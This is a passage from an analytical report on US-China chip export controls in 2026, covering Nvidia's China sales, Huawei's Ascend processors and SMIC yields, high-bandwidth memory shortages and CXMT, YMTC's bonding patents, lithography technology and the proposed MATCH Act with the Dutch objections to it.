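Chinese companies also rushed to order a weaker card that needed no American licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500s, worth over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean account of the same Reuters story, put total Chinese orders above 6 million, while Nvidia expected to supply at most 3 million worldwide in 2027. Buyers may have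 inflated their orders, since Nvidia had told some of them to expect only 5–10% of what they ordered. Still, the card performs about as well as the RTX 6000D, which Chinese companies had considered overpriced a year earlier.

### Huawei's processors and SMIC's factories

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the Ascend 910C, which combines two silicon dies in one package, does roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of about 12,500, or 79% of the H200's. Its memory is about two thirds as fast as the H200's.

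Huawei's progress since then has been uneven. In September 2025 it announced that its next chip, the Ascend 950, would do 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a TPP of only 8,000. Huawei planned to make up for its slower chips by linking up to 8,192 of them in a single system. A large Huawei system can match the computing speed of a smaller Nvidia one, but it uses more electricity and far more silicon.

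The silicon comes mostly from SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it makes 7-nanometre chips by printing the finest layers in several passes, which adds cost and defects. In early 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the yield on Huawei's AI processors had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year.

SMIC can double its output of 910Cs without adding machines if it raises its yield from 20% to 40%. A standard 12-inch wafer has room for around 80 dies of the size Huawei uses. At a yield of 20%, about 16 dies work, enough for eight 910Cs, which use two dies each. At 40%, about 32 dies work, enough for 16 910Cs.

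Estimates of how many Ascends Huawei makes vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Past sales are an unreliable guide to what SMIC can make, because some earlier Ascends contained dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary, apparently without knowing they were for Huawei.

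SMIC's published capacity is an even less helpful guide to how many AI processors it can make. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, gives the figure as about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. That includes capacity for all the older chips SMIC makes for cars and household appliances. At 16 processors per wafer, 600,000 Ascend 910Cs would take about 37,500 twelve-inch wafers a year, under 1% of SMIC's total capacity. But only a small part of that capacity can be used for 7-nanometre chips, and every Ascend also needs scarce high-bandwidth memory.

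### CUDA

Even a Chinese chip that matched the H200's specifications would be hard for many developers to use. Nvidia has spent almost two decades building CUDA, the software that lets programmers run general calculations on its chips.

An AI model mostly repeats a few kinds of mathematical operation an enormous number of times. For each kind, a chip needs a small program called a kernel, which divides the work among thousands of processing units and moves data in and out of memory at the right moment. A badly written kernel can leave most of the chip idle. Nvidia supplies libraries of tuned kernels, and popular tools such as PyTorch use them automatically, so most researchers never have to write their own.

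Huawei has its own version of CUDA, called CANN, and has been opening its code to outside developers. But a company that moves from Nvidia to Ascend has to replace any custom kernels, tune the new ones and find out why a model now gives slightly different results. In the economic model above, CUDA lowers the elasticity of substitution, which makes a rival chip a worse replacement than one would expect from its speed.

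This hold is strongest in training. A training run uses thousands of chips together for weeks, and one unreliable chip or connection can interrupt all of them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025 but went back to Nvidia after persistent technical problems, the *Financial Times* reported. Inference is less demanding because it needs fewer kinds of kernel and a company can spread requests over many small groups of chips.

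Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the switch even easier. Once a volunteer or company adapts a popular model to Ascend, everyone else can use the result. Tao notes that vLLM Ascend, an open-source project for running models on Huawei's chips, already supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, says in the same article that Ascend and chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, can handle many inference tasks. State media have an obvious interest in saying so, but Beijing's decision to reserve its H200 approvals for training suggests that officials also consider Chinese chips better suited to inference than to training.

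### Sales at the end of 2026

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, amid questions about his ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over chip smuggling. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

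If the chips cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought 80,000 to 96,000 of them, roughly a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May. That is also far below the 600,000 in Hong Kong, so Chinese customers had probably not yet paid for most of that stockpile.

American officials disagreed about what to do next. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", a few days after BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that controls would be "tightened up" if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He also promised stricter procedures for sales of next-generation chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*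 (2026).

Hassett's condition concerned smuggled chips, and he did not announce an end to H200 licences. Congress may go further. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said on 3 December that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). As of early December, the January rule still allowed H200 exports, but Nvidia was not making any and China had not approved large imports.

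### Whether to sell

Huang, whom Nvidia had by then reinstated, argued for selling at the same hearing. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He has also argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Nvidia profits from this position, but the argument is serious. A Chinese developer who uses Nvidia chips writes software for CUDA, so Huawei loses a sale and a user who would have helped improve Huawei's software.

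Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite view, that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He reasons that China is short of computing power and every imported chip gives it more. Anthropic has an interest here too, since Chinese developers compete with it.

Much of the dispute depends on whether demand or production limits Huawei's sales of Ascend chips. If Huawei could make more Ascends than people wanted, each H200 sold to China would mostly replace an Ascend, and a ban would give Huawei business without reducing China's computing power much. If Huawei can already sell every Ascend it makes, each H200 adds to China's computing power, and refusing to sell it leaves a Chinese company without a substitute.

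Evidence from late 2026 suggests a chip shortage. Prices for H200 servers had tripled, and companies were placing very large orders for a card they had recently turned down. The number of approved chips is also large compared with Chinese production. If all 879,868 were H200s, their combined computing speed would be nearly twice that of the 600,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026.

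Selling chips to China does less to preserve its dependence on American suppliers than Huang suggests, because the Chinese government decides how the chips are used. It allows in H200s mainly for training, where Huawei is weakest, and steers companies towards domestic chips for inference, where switching is easiest. China therefore gets help with training, its hardest problem, while Huawei keeps a growing inference market in which to improve. American refusals to sell probably sped up this policy, but Chinese officials kept to it after the United States offered the H200, so renewed sales are unlikely to undo it.

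The case for refusing to sell is therefore stronger for now, but it weakens as Huawei's output grows. Once Chinese factories can supply the domestic market, withholding H200s will do China little harm, and Nvidia will have lost its revenue and developers there.

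## High-bandwidth memory

Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for every Ascend processor, but Downing reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) that no Chinese company was making it in volume by late November 2026. Nearly all of the world's supply comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. BIS has restricted sales to China since December 2024, and by October 2026 Chinese chip designers could not get enough HBM to raise their output.

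### Why AI needs fast memory

Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model can answer, as it does with the H20, because the processor has to read the model's parameters for every token. Parameters are the numbers learned in training, and a token is a word or part of a word.

A model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes, all of which a chip must read from memory to generate each token. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 100 ÷ 4,000 = 0.025 seconds, and a single user gets at most 40 tokens per second. Doubling the chip's computing speed without changing its memory would not raise this limit. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will read 9,600 gigabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026). That raises the limit to 96 tokens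 per second.

Developers can use memory more efficiently. A processor serving many users at once can read a parameter once and use it for all of them, and many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. But the processor must also store intermediate results for every conversation and reread them constantly, so serving more users takes more memory.

### How HBM is made

HBM stores data the same way as the ordinary DRAM in a laptop, but it has many more connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's H200, has 1,024 data wires, compared with 64 in a laptop memory module. Each HBM3E wire carries at least 9.2 billion bits per second, which gives the stack a total of about 1,200 gigabytes per second. An ordinary circuit board has no room for thousands of wires, so packaging plants mount the stacks and the processor close together on a piece of silicon.

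To build a stack, the manufacturer drills thousands of tiny holes through each DRAM chip, fills them with metal so they can carry data up and down the stack, and grinds the chip thin. Machines called thermocompression bonders then join the chips one on top of another with heat and pressure, as Wang explains in *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents* (2026).

A single bad joint can ruin a stack, along with the good chips in it. If each bonding step succeeds 96% of the time, 72% of eight-layer stacks will work (0.96 to the eighth power). The figure falls to 61% for 12 layers and 52% for 16. Taller stacks hold more data, so manufacturers keep adding layers despite the losses.

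### The December 2024 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its control on HBM on 2 December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Exporters need a licence to send China any HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack that delivers 1,200 gigabytes per second from an area of 120 square millimetres has a density of 10, five times the threshold. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. A limit on bandwidth alone would have been easier to avoid, because chip designers could have used a larger number of smaller stacks.

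Samsung and SK Hynix manufacture in South Korea, but they use American technology, so the foreign direct product rule covers their HBM too. The United States therefore did not need South Korea to pass a similar law. An exception lets American and allied companies send HBM without a licence to packaging plants that such companies own in China, provided they track it. The exception applies only to HBM with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which excludes modern stacks.

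The rule covers HBM sold on its own. Once a packaging plant has attached the memory to a processor, the rules for that processor apply instead. This is why Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which contains 96 gigabytes of HBM, in early 2025. Smugglers have also used this gap, according to reporting by The Information that Stan summarises in *HBM smuggling* (2026).

Chinese companies had expected the rule. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling HBM from Samsung, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The rule, once issued, gave exporters until 31 December to comply. SemiAnalysis later estimated that China had obtained about 13 million stacks. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, less than three years' production at the 600,000 that Huawei reportedly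 planned for 2026. The stockpile probably delayed the rule's effect, but much of it was an older generation of HBM that is too slow for Huawei's newest chips.

### The shortage of 2026

In 2026 demand from AI companies made HBM scarce everywhere. Ordinary memory ran short as well, partly because HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as standard DRAM. When a manufacturer switches a production line to HBM, it makes much less memory overall.

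Chinese chip designers passed the cost on to their customers. By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%. Even the older 910C cost over 110,000 yuan, up from about 90,000 at the start of the year.

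American controls explain only part of these price increases, since HBM became more expensive for everyone. The gap between prices inside and outside China better measures the controls' effect. Reuters reported that Chinese companies increasingly buy from grey-market dealers, who typically charge several times what foreign buyers pay. This markup greatly raises the cost of an AI processor, because memory makes up a large share of that cost.

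### CXMT's first HBM3E

The shortage has helped CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. Nikkei Asia reported in February 2026 that HP, Dell, Acer and Asus were considering its memory for their computers. By July CXMT was charging more than Samsung for DRAM, according to a story linked in Sohail's *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (2026). Foreign customers take a political risk, since the Pentagon put CXMT back on its list of Chinese military companies in June, as DIGITIMES noted in *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026).

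CXMT is much further behind in HBM. In August 2026 it began making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. This was "risk production", in which a manufacturer makes chips before it has finished proving the process. In late October CXMT expected to start limited production within two months, although only 20–30% of its chips were usable, according to Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026). About 70% of SK Hynix's are usable, so CXMT would have to process 2 to 3.5 times as much silicon as SK Hynix for the same output.

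HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) breaks the lower figure down into a 30% yield in making the chips and a 70% yield in stacking and packaging them, which multiply to 21%. If this is right, CXMT's main difficulty is making good DRAM chips for HBM rather than stacking them. American controls on chipmaking machines make that harder to fix.

The working stacks are slower than their name suggests. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests they performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, which runs at about 800 gigabytes per second. The stacks will probably also cost more than comparable foreign memory.

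On purely commercial grounds, CXMT would do better to wait before making HBM. Every wafer it uses for HBM at these yields is unavailable for ordinary DRAM, which is selling at very high prices. But Chinese AI companies have few other sources of HBM, and manufacturers usually improve their yields by making more chips, as SMIC did with Huawei's processors.

South Korean prosecutors say CXMT obtained an 18-nanometre process for ordinary DRAM that Samsung had spent five years and about 1.6 trillion won developing (권, 2026, *HBM 잘나가자 삼성·SK하이닉스에 특허공세…美 소송부터 中 기술유출까지*). A former Samsung researcher who helped found CXMT testified in Seoul in August that its leaders had tried to use stolen Samsung information. The court had not yet decided whether to accept the testimony. If the account is true, it shows a limit of export controls, because engineers can take manufacturing knowledge with them when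 they change jobs.

### Who makes Huawei's HBM?

Huawei says its Ascend 950 chips use two types of HBM of its own, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, but it has not said where or how they are made. One suspected manufacturer is SwaySure, a state-controlled DRAM company in Shenzhen. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) relays claims, which Huawei denies, that Huawei already runs memory factories through a joint venture with SwaySure. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) describes a plan for the two companies and the government to build a new factory, but that factory could not have made the memory in chips Huawei is already selling.

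Huawei may still depend on Korean memory. In November 2026, The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers the Ascend 960DT would mostly use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and had asked some of them to obtain the memory themselves. Both Korean companies told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

The announced specifications of the 960DT are consistent with this report. Huawei's figures of 288 gigabytes of memory and 9,600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth exactly match eight of the larger HBM3E stacks, which provide 36 gigabytes and 1,200 gigabytes per second each. Those stacks normally have 12 layers, while CXMT's have eight and would hold about 24 gigabytes each.

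Buying that memory on the black market would be expensive. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Eight units would cost about $32,000, almost as much as Huawei was charging for a complete 950DT in September. The report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no figures for the size of the trade, so smuggled HBM could be going into many Ascends or only a few. But Huawei would have no reason to send its customers looking for HBM if it had enough.

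### Designing around HBM

Dividing the work of running a model between two types of chip can reduce the need for fast memory. Processing a user's question takes less memory bandwidth than generating the answer, because the chip can handle many of the question's tokens at once. Huawei makes the Ascend 950PR for processing questions, with memory that runs at 1,600 gigabytes per second, and the 950DT for generating answers and for training. In September the 950PR sold for just over 80,000 yuan, about a third of the price of the 950DT. The two chips share a processor design, so the price difference probably comes largely from the memory.

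Huawei is also working on a different kind of HBM, which it will present at a chip design conference in San Francisco in February 2027. This memory has 4,096 data wires, twice as many as the newest standard, HBM4, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). Each wire could therefore run at half the speed of HBM4's for the same total bandwidth, which could suit a manufacturer whose DRAM is slower than Samsung's.

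The design may be difficult to manufacture. Huawei's researchers use hybrid bonding, which joins metal contacts directly, without solder, to fit more connections into the same area. They bond five whole wafers together and then cut them into stacks, so a factory cannot remove faulty chips before stacking. If 90% of the chips on each wafer work, only 59% of stacks will have no faulty chips. If only 30% work, as reported for CXMT's HBM3E chips, about 0.2% of stacks will. Repair circuits can rescue some faulty chips, but the design still needs a much higher share of working DRAM chips than has been reported for CXMT.

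CXMT's alternative to HBM is custom DRAM for three-dimensional chips that combine memory and processing more closely. Sohail reports that Chinese firms have made several sample chips, but nobody knows whether these can match HBM for running AI models or what they would cost in volume. Samsung and SK Hynix are more cautious because they already earn so much from standard memory.

### YMTC's patents and a chokepoint in reverse

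Korean companies may need Chinese technology for another kind of memory, NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Flash manufacturers build hundreds of layers of memory cells, and as they approach 400 layers, mechanical stress can damage the control circuits on the same wafer. YMTC, a company in Wuhan, avoids this by making the cells and the circuits on separate wafers and bonding them together. It has mass-produced flash this way since 2019.

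Samsung and SK Hynix have both licensed parts of YMTC's hybrid bonding technology in exchange for rights to their own patents, according to a November 2026 Nikkei Asia report described in 凤凰网's *400层闪存遇瓶颈，日媒称三星与SK海力士向长江存储寻求混合键合专利授权* (2026). Nikkei cited three unnamed people, and none of the companies has confirmed the deals. They are plausible, though, because YMTC had published 119 patents related to hybrid bonding by January 2024, compared with 83 for Samsung and 11 for SK Hynix by 2023. Samsung has also confirmed that it began mass-producing flash with bonded wafers in August 2026.

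Such deals could soon need the Chinese government's approval. A draft rule of 16 October 2026 would require a licence to export certain designs for flash and DRAM, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026). It would cover designs that use wafer bonding, transfer at least 1.5 gigabits per second or store at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre. Finished chips and drives would stay exempt, according to Downing's *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (2026). Provincial officials would have 30 working days to decide on an application. Exporters already have to register, although the rule is still a draft.

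Refusing a patent licence would put less immediate pressure on Samsung than the American rule puts on Huawei. Samsung already knows how to make bonded flash, so it could make it without a licence and risk being sued. YMTC has been suing Micron over patents since 2023, and a licence from another patent holder would not protect Samsung against YMTC's claims. Chinese courts could also put pressure on the Korean companies' factories in China. But YMTC would lose royalties and access to Korean patents if Beijing blocked the licensing deals.

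The licences reported so far concern flash memory, which AI processors do not use as working memory. The draft rule could affect AI more directly if Korean manufacturers adopt hybrid bonding for taller HBM stacks and need to license Chinese patents for it.

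## Lithography machines

The Chinese factories that make Huawei's processors and CXMT's memory cannot buy the machines that TSMC and SK Hynix use to print their finest circuit patterns. Those machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, also mostly from ASML. In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law meant to stop ASML from selling or repairing many of those DUV machines in China.

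### How small a machine can print

A lithography machine shrinks the photomask's pattern as it projects it onto the wafer. Light spreads out when it passes through small openings, so the pattern blurs below a certain size. This formula gives the limit:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest feature is the width of one line in a dense pattern of equal lines and gaps. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus on the wafer. The factor k covers everything else, such as the photoresist and the angle of the light. Engineers have spent decades reducing k, but it cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

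The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography. The water lets them focus a wider cone of light, which raises the aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. EUV machines have a much smaller aperture, but their wavelength is 14 times shorter.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | k | Smallest feature |
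|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV without water | 193 nm | 0.93 | 0.28 | 58 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.30 | 12 nm |
| Newest EUV ("high-NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.30 | 7 nm |

Even with k at 0.25, an immersion machine could not print features smaller than about 36 nm in one exposure. The names of chip generations don't match the width of their lines. In TSMC's 7-nanometre chips, the finest wires are about 40 nm apart from centre to centre, so each is about 20 nm wide. These wires are too fine for a DUV machine to print in one exposure, though an EUV machine can.

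### Printing one layer several times

A factory without EUV can split a fine pattern into coarser ones. An immersion machine can print lines whose centres are 80 nm apart. In double patterning, the machine prints one set of lines, the factory etches them, and the machine then prints a second set in the gaps. The centres of the finished lines are 40 nm apart.

The second set of lines has to land within a few nanometres of its intended position, or neighbouring lines may touch and ruin the chip. Export rules for DUV machines therefore depend partly on how accurately a machine can align one exposure with another.

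Another method needs less alignment. The factory prints one set of lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls where each line stood. Doing this twice reduces the spacing from 80 nm to 20 nm, as fine as an EUV machine can print. But this method produces only parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

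Every extra pass requires more coating, etching and cleaning, and often another photomask. It can also damage the chip. Suppose a processor has ten very fine layers and 99% of chips survive each pass. If each layer takes one pass, 90% of chips survive, but if each takes four, for a total of 40 passes, only 67% do. SMIC uses multiple passes per layer to make Huawei's 7-nanometre processors, which helps explain their low yields.

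Repeated exposure also takes more machine time. A DUV machine that can expose 280 wafers an hour finishes only 70 if each needs four exposures. China can make advanced chips without EUV, but it therefore needs many more DUV machines to make the same number of chips.

### Inside an EUV machine

ASML's machines make EUV light from molten tin because no ordinary lamp or laser produces EUV light strong enough for a chip factory. A nozzle fires about 50,000 droplets of tin a second into a vacuum. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off light at 13.5 nm.

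Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so EUV machines operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and reflect only about 70% of the light. After 11 reflections, including one off the photomask, about 2% is left (0.7 to the eleventh power). A 250-watt source therefore delivers only about 5 watts to the wafer, and weaker light makes each exposure take longer.

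ASML depends on a few specialised suppliers. Two German companies, Trumpf and Zeiss, make the lasers and the mirrors, respectively. The light sources come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. Cymer gives the United States a strong legal claim over ASML's machines, because their most difficult component is partly American.

Nikon and Canon, ASML's Japanese competitors, also worked on EUV but gave up. ASML delivered its first experimental machines in 2006 and kept going with help from Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which bought shares in 2012 and paid for part of the research. Chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until about 2019. A new competitor would have to find or develop equivalent mirrors and lasers, then sell to a handful of chipmakers that already have working machines.

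### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has never shipped one there. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which the Netherlands did not yet restrict.

In January 2023, three months after the first broad American controls, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States on restricting their own toolmakers. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's most advanced immersion machines in September.

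The Dutch rule left out two slightly older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 BIS restricted their sale to advanced Chinese factories by lowering to zero the amount of American content such machines could have before US export rules applied. The Dutch government took over licensing of both models in September 2024, regaining control over these sales while bringing its policy closer to American policy.

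Chinese companies still bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+ reports that over 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories, and that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore take years to have its full effect.

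### Who repairs the machines

A ban on servicing could work faster. Toolmakers station engineers at chip factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, such as the lasers that produce DUV light. American companies are not allowed to do this work at advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

Estimates of how long the machines would last without ASML vary. IO+ reports that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk cites some experts who think the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself doubts that Chinese factories would halt, because most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could work for the factories directly.

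Spare parts would be harder to replace than people. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might be able to supply light sources, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts for many chipmaking machines. But a factory that uses a worse laser or lens may lose the precise alignment that repeated exposure requires. Its machines might then be able to make simple chips but not AI processors.

### The MATCH Act

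Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026. It would have the Commerce Department identify "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make, such as immersion DUV machines, and would end sales of it to anywhere in China. The bill also names five Chinese companies, CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, whose factories would lose access to all foreign equipment, servicing and technical support, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the sponsors.

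As introduced, the bill gave allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines. It could do this through the foreign direct product rule, since ASML and Tokyo Electron both use American technology.

A substitute version that Representative Michael Baumgartner offered in a House committee in April allows more time. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the process would work as follows:

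1. American officials would start negotiating with allies immediately and would have 90 days to review which machines and factories to restrict.
2. After 240 days, they would have to certify that every allied supplier had adequate controls, or give Congress a list of those that did not. The Commerce Department could extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
3. The department would then restrict equipment from the countries on the list and require a licence for servicing it at the Chinese factories concerned.
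4. If a country later adopted matching controls, the department could lift the American ones. The whole law would expire after five years.

Chinese companies would use the extra time under a later deadline to stockpile machines and parts. If the bill became law in mid-December 2026, allies would have until mid-May 2027 under the original version and until mid-August under the substitute, or mid-October with the extension. In November, press reports were still giving the original deadline of 150 days.

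The substitute's test for chokepoint equipment also depends on whether China makes a comparable machine in high volume, so a successful Chinese DUV programme could eventually take DUV machines off the list.

Supporters moved the bill into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval it needed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A few days later, Senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

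The negotiated defence bill, released late on 8 December, included the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill the next day, before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg reported that Congress was on course to pass the new export controls within days. As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote, so the MATCH Act was not law.

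### The Dutch objection and the sponsors' reply

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what Dutch companies may export. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the proposed US restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The government prefers to judge exports case by case. Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, wants allies to agree on controls through consultation.

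Dutch critics add that the United States let Nvidia sell the H200 to China while asking ASML to give up sales there. The same defence bill would partly address this complaint by barring sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

The United States has tried to force its allies to follow its trade restrictions before, with poor results. ChinaTalk gives the example of 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan lifted the sanctions a few months later. The comparison is imperfect because the United States has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking equipment for years. ASML also depends more on American technology than the pipeline's builders did, because it cannot make an EUV machine without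 Cymer.

But the United States could not cut ASML off for long without hurting itself. Intel needs ASML's machines, as does TSMC, which uses them to make Nvidia's processors. American officials would have to hope that ASML obeyed before they had to carry out the threat. ASML probably would obey, although doing so might break Chinese law. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials, including the rare earths used in chipmaking machines.

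Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that limiting sales would only lead Chinese competitors to develop their own machines faster. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the bill who chairs the House committee on China, answered a similar concern in the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, saying Beijing would "inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and eventually push ASML out of the market. The sponsors also consider the current arrangement unfair to American toolmakers, which have lost Chinese business that their Dutch and Japanese competitors keep.

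### How much ASML earns in China

China accounted for 33% of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, or about €10.8 billion, according to IO+. ASML expects China's share to be about 20% in 2026, according to Quell.

Chinese purchases have probably fallen much less than these percentages suggest, because AI companies' demand for chips has increased ASML's sales elsewhere. The company sold a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a fifth of a year's sales would be about €9.4 billion.

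Estimates of what the MATCH Act would cost ASML vary even more. A commonly cited figure is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in lost service revenue, or 3–4% of the company's 2025 revenue. Dassen has warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, presumably including lost sales of machines that Chinese customers would no longer buy if nobody could maintain them. *Het Financieele Dagblad* estimates that a total of up to $9 billion in sales to China is at risk.

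ASML could survive any of these losses, since it earned a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter. It could also sell some of the machines elsewhere because AI demand is so strong. A ban would have hurt ASML more in a year when other customers were buying less.

### China's own DUV machines

Lithography machines came first on the 2018 list of technologies that China could not make well enough, so China's effort to replace ASML is much older than the MATCH Act. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that by July 2026 China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. Huawei is central to this work. It backs important suppliers and helps connect them with chipmakers such as SMIC, according to *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026).

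James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives a Chinese target of five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. At that rate, China would need about 60 years to replace the roughly 300 machines already in its factories. Production could grow, but Chinese makers would need many more precision lenses, lasers and moving stages, which are hard to make in large numbers.

The quality of the machines is also uncertain. A machine that prints 40 nm lines but aligns successive exposures badly would be little use for making 7 nm chips. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said in October 2026 that China had announced a 193 nm machine a few years earlier, but that he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production. He may have meant an earlier model than the one that went into production in July.

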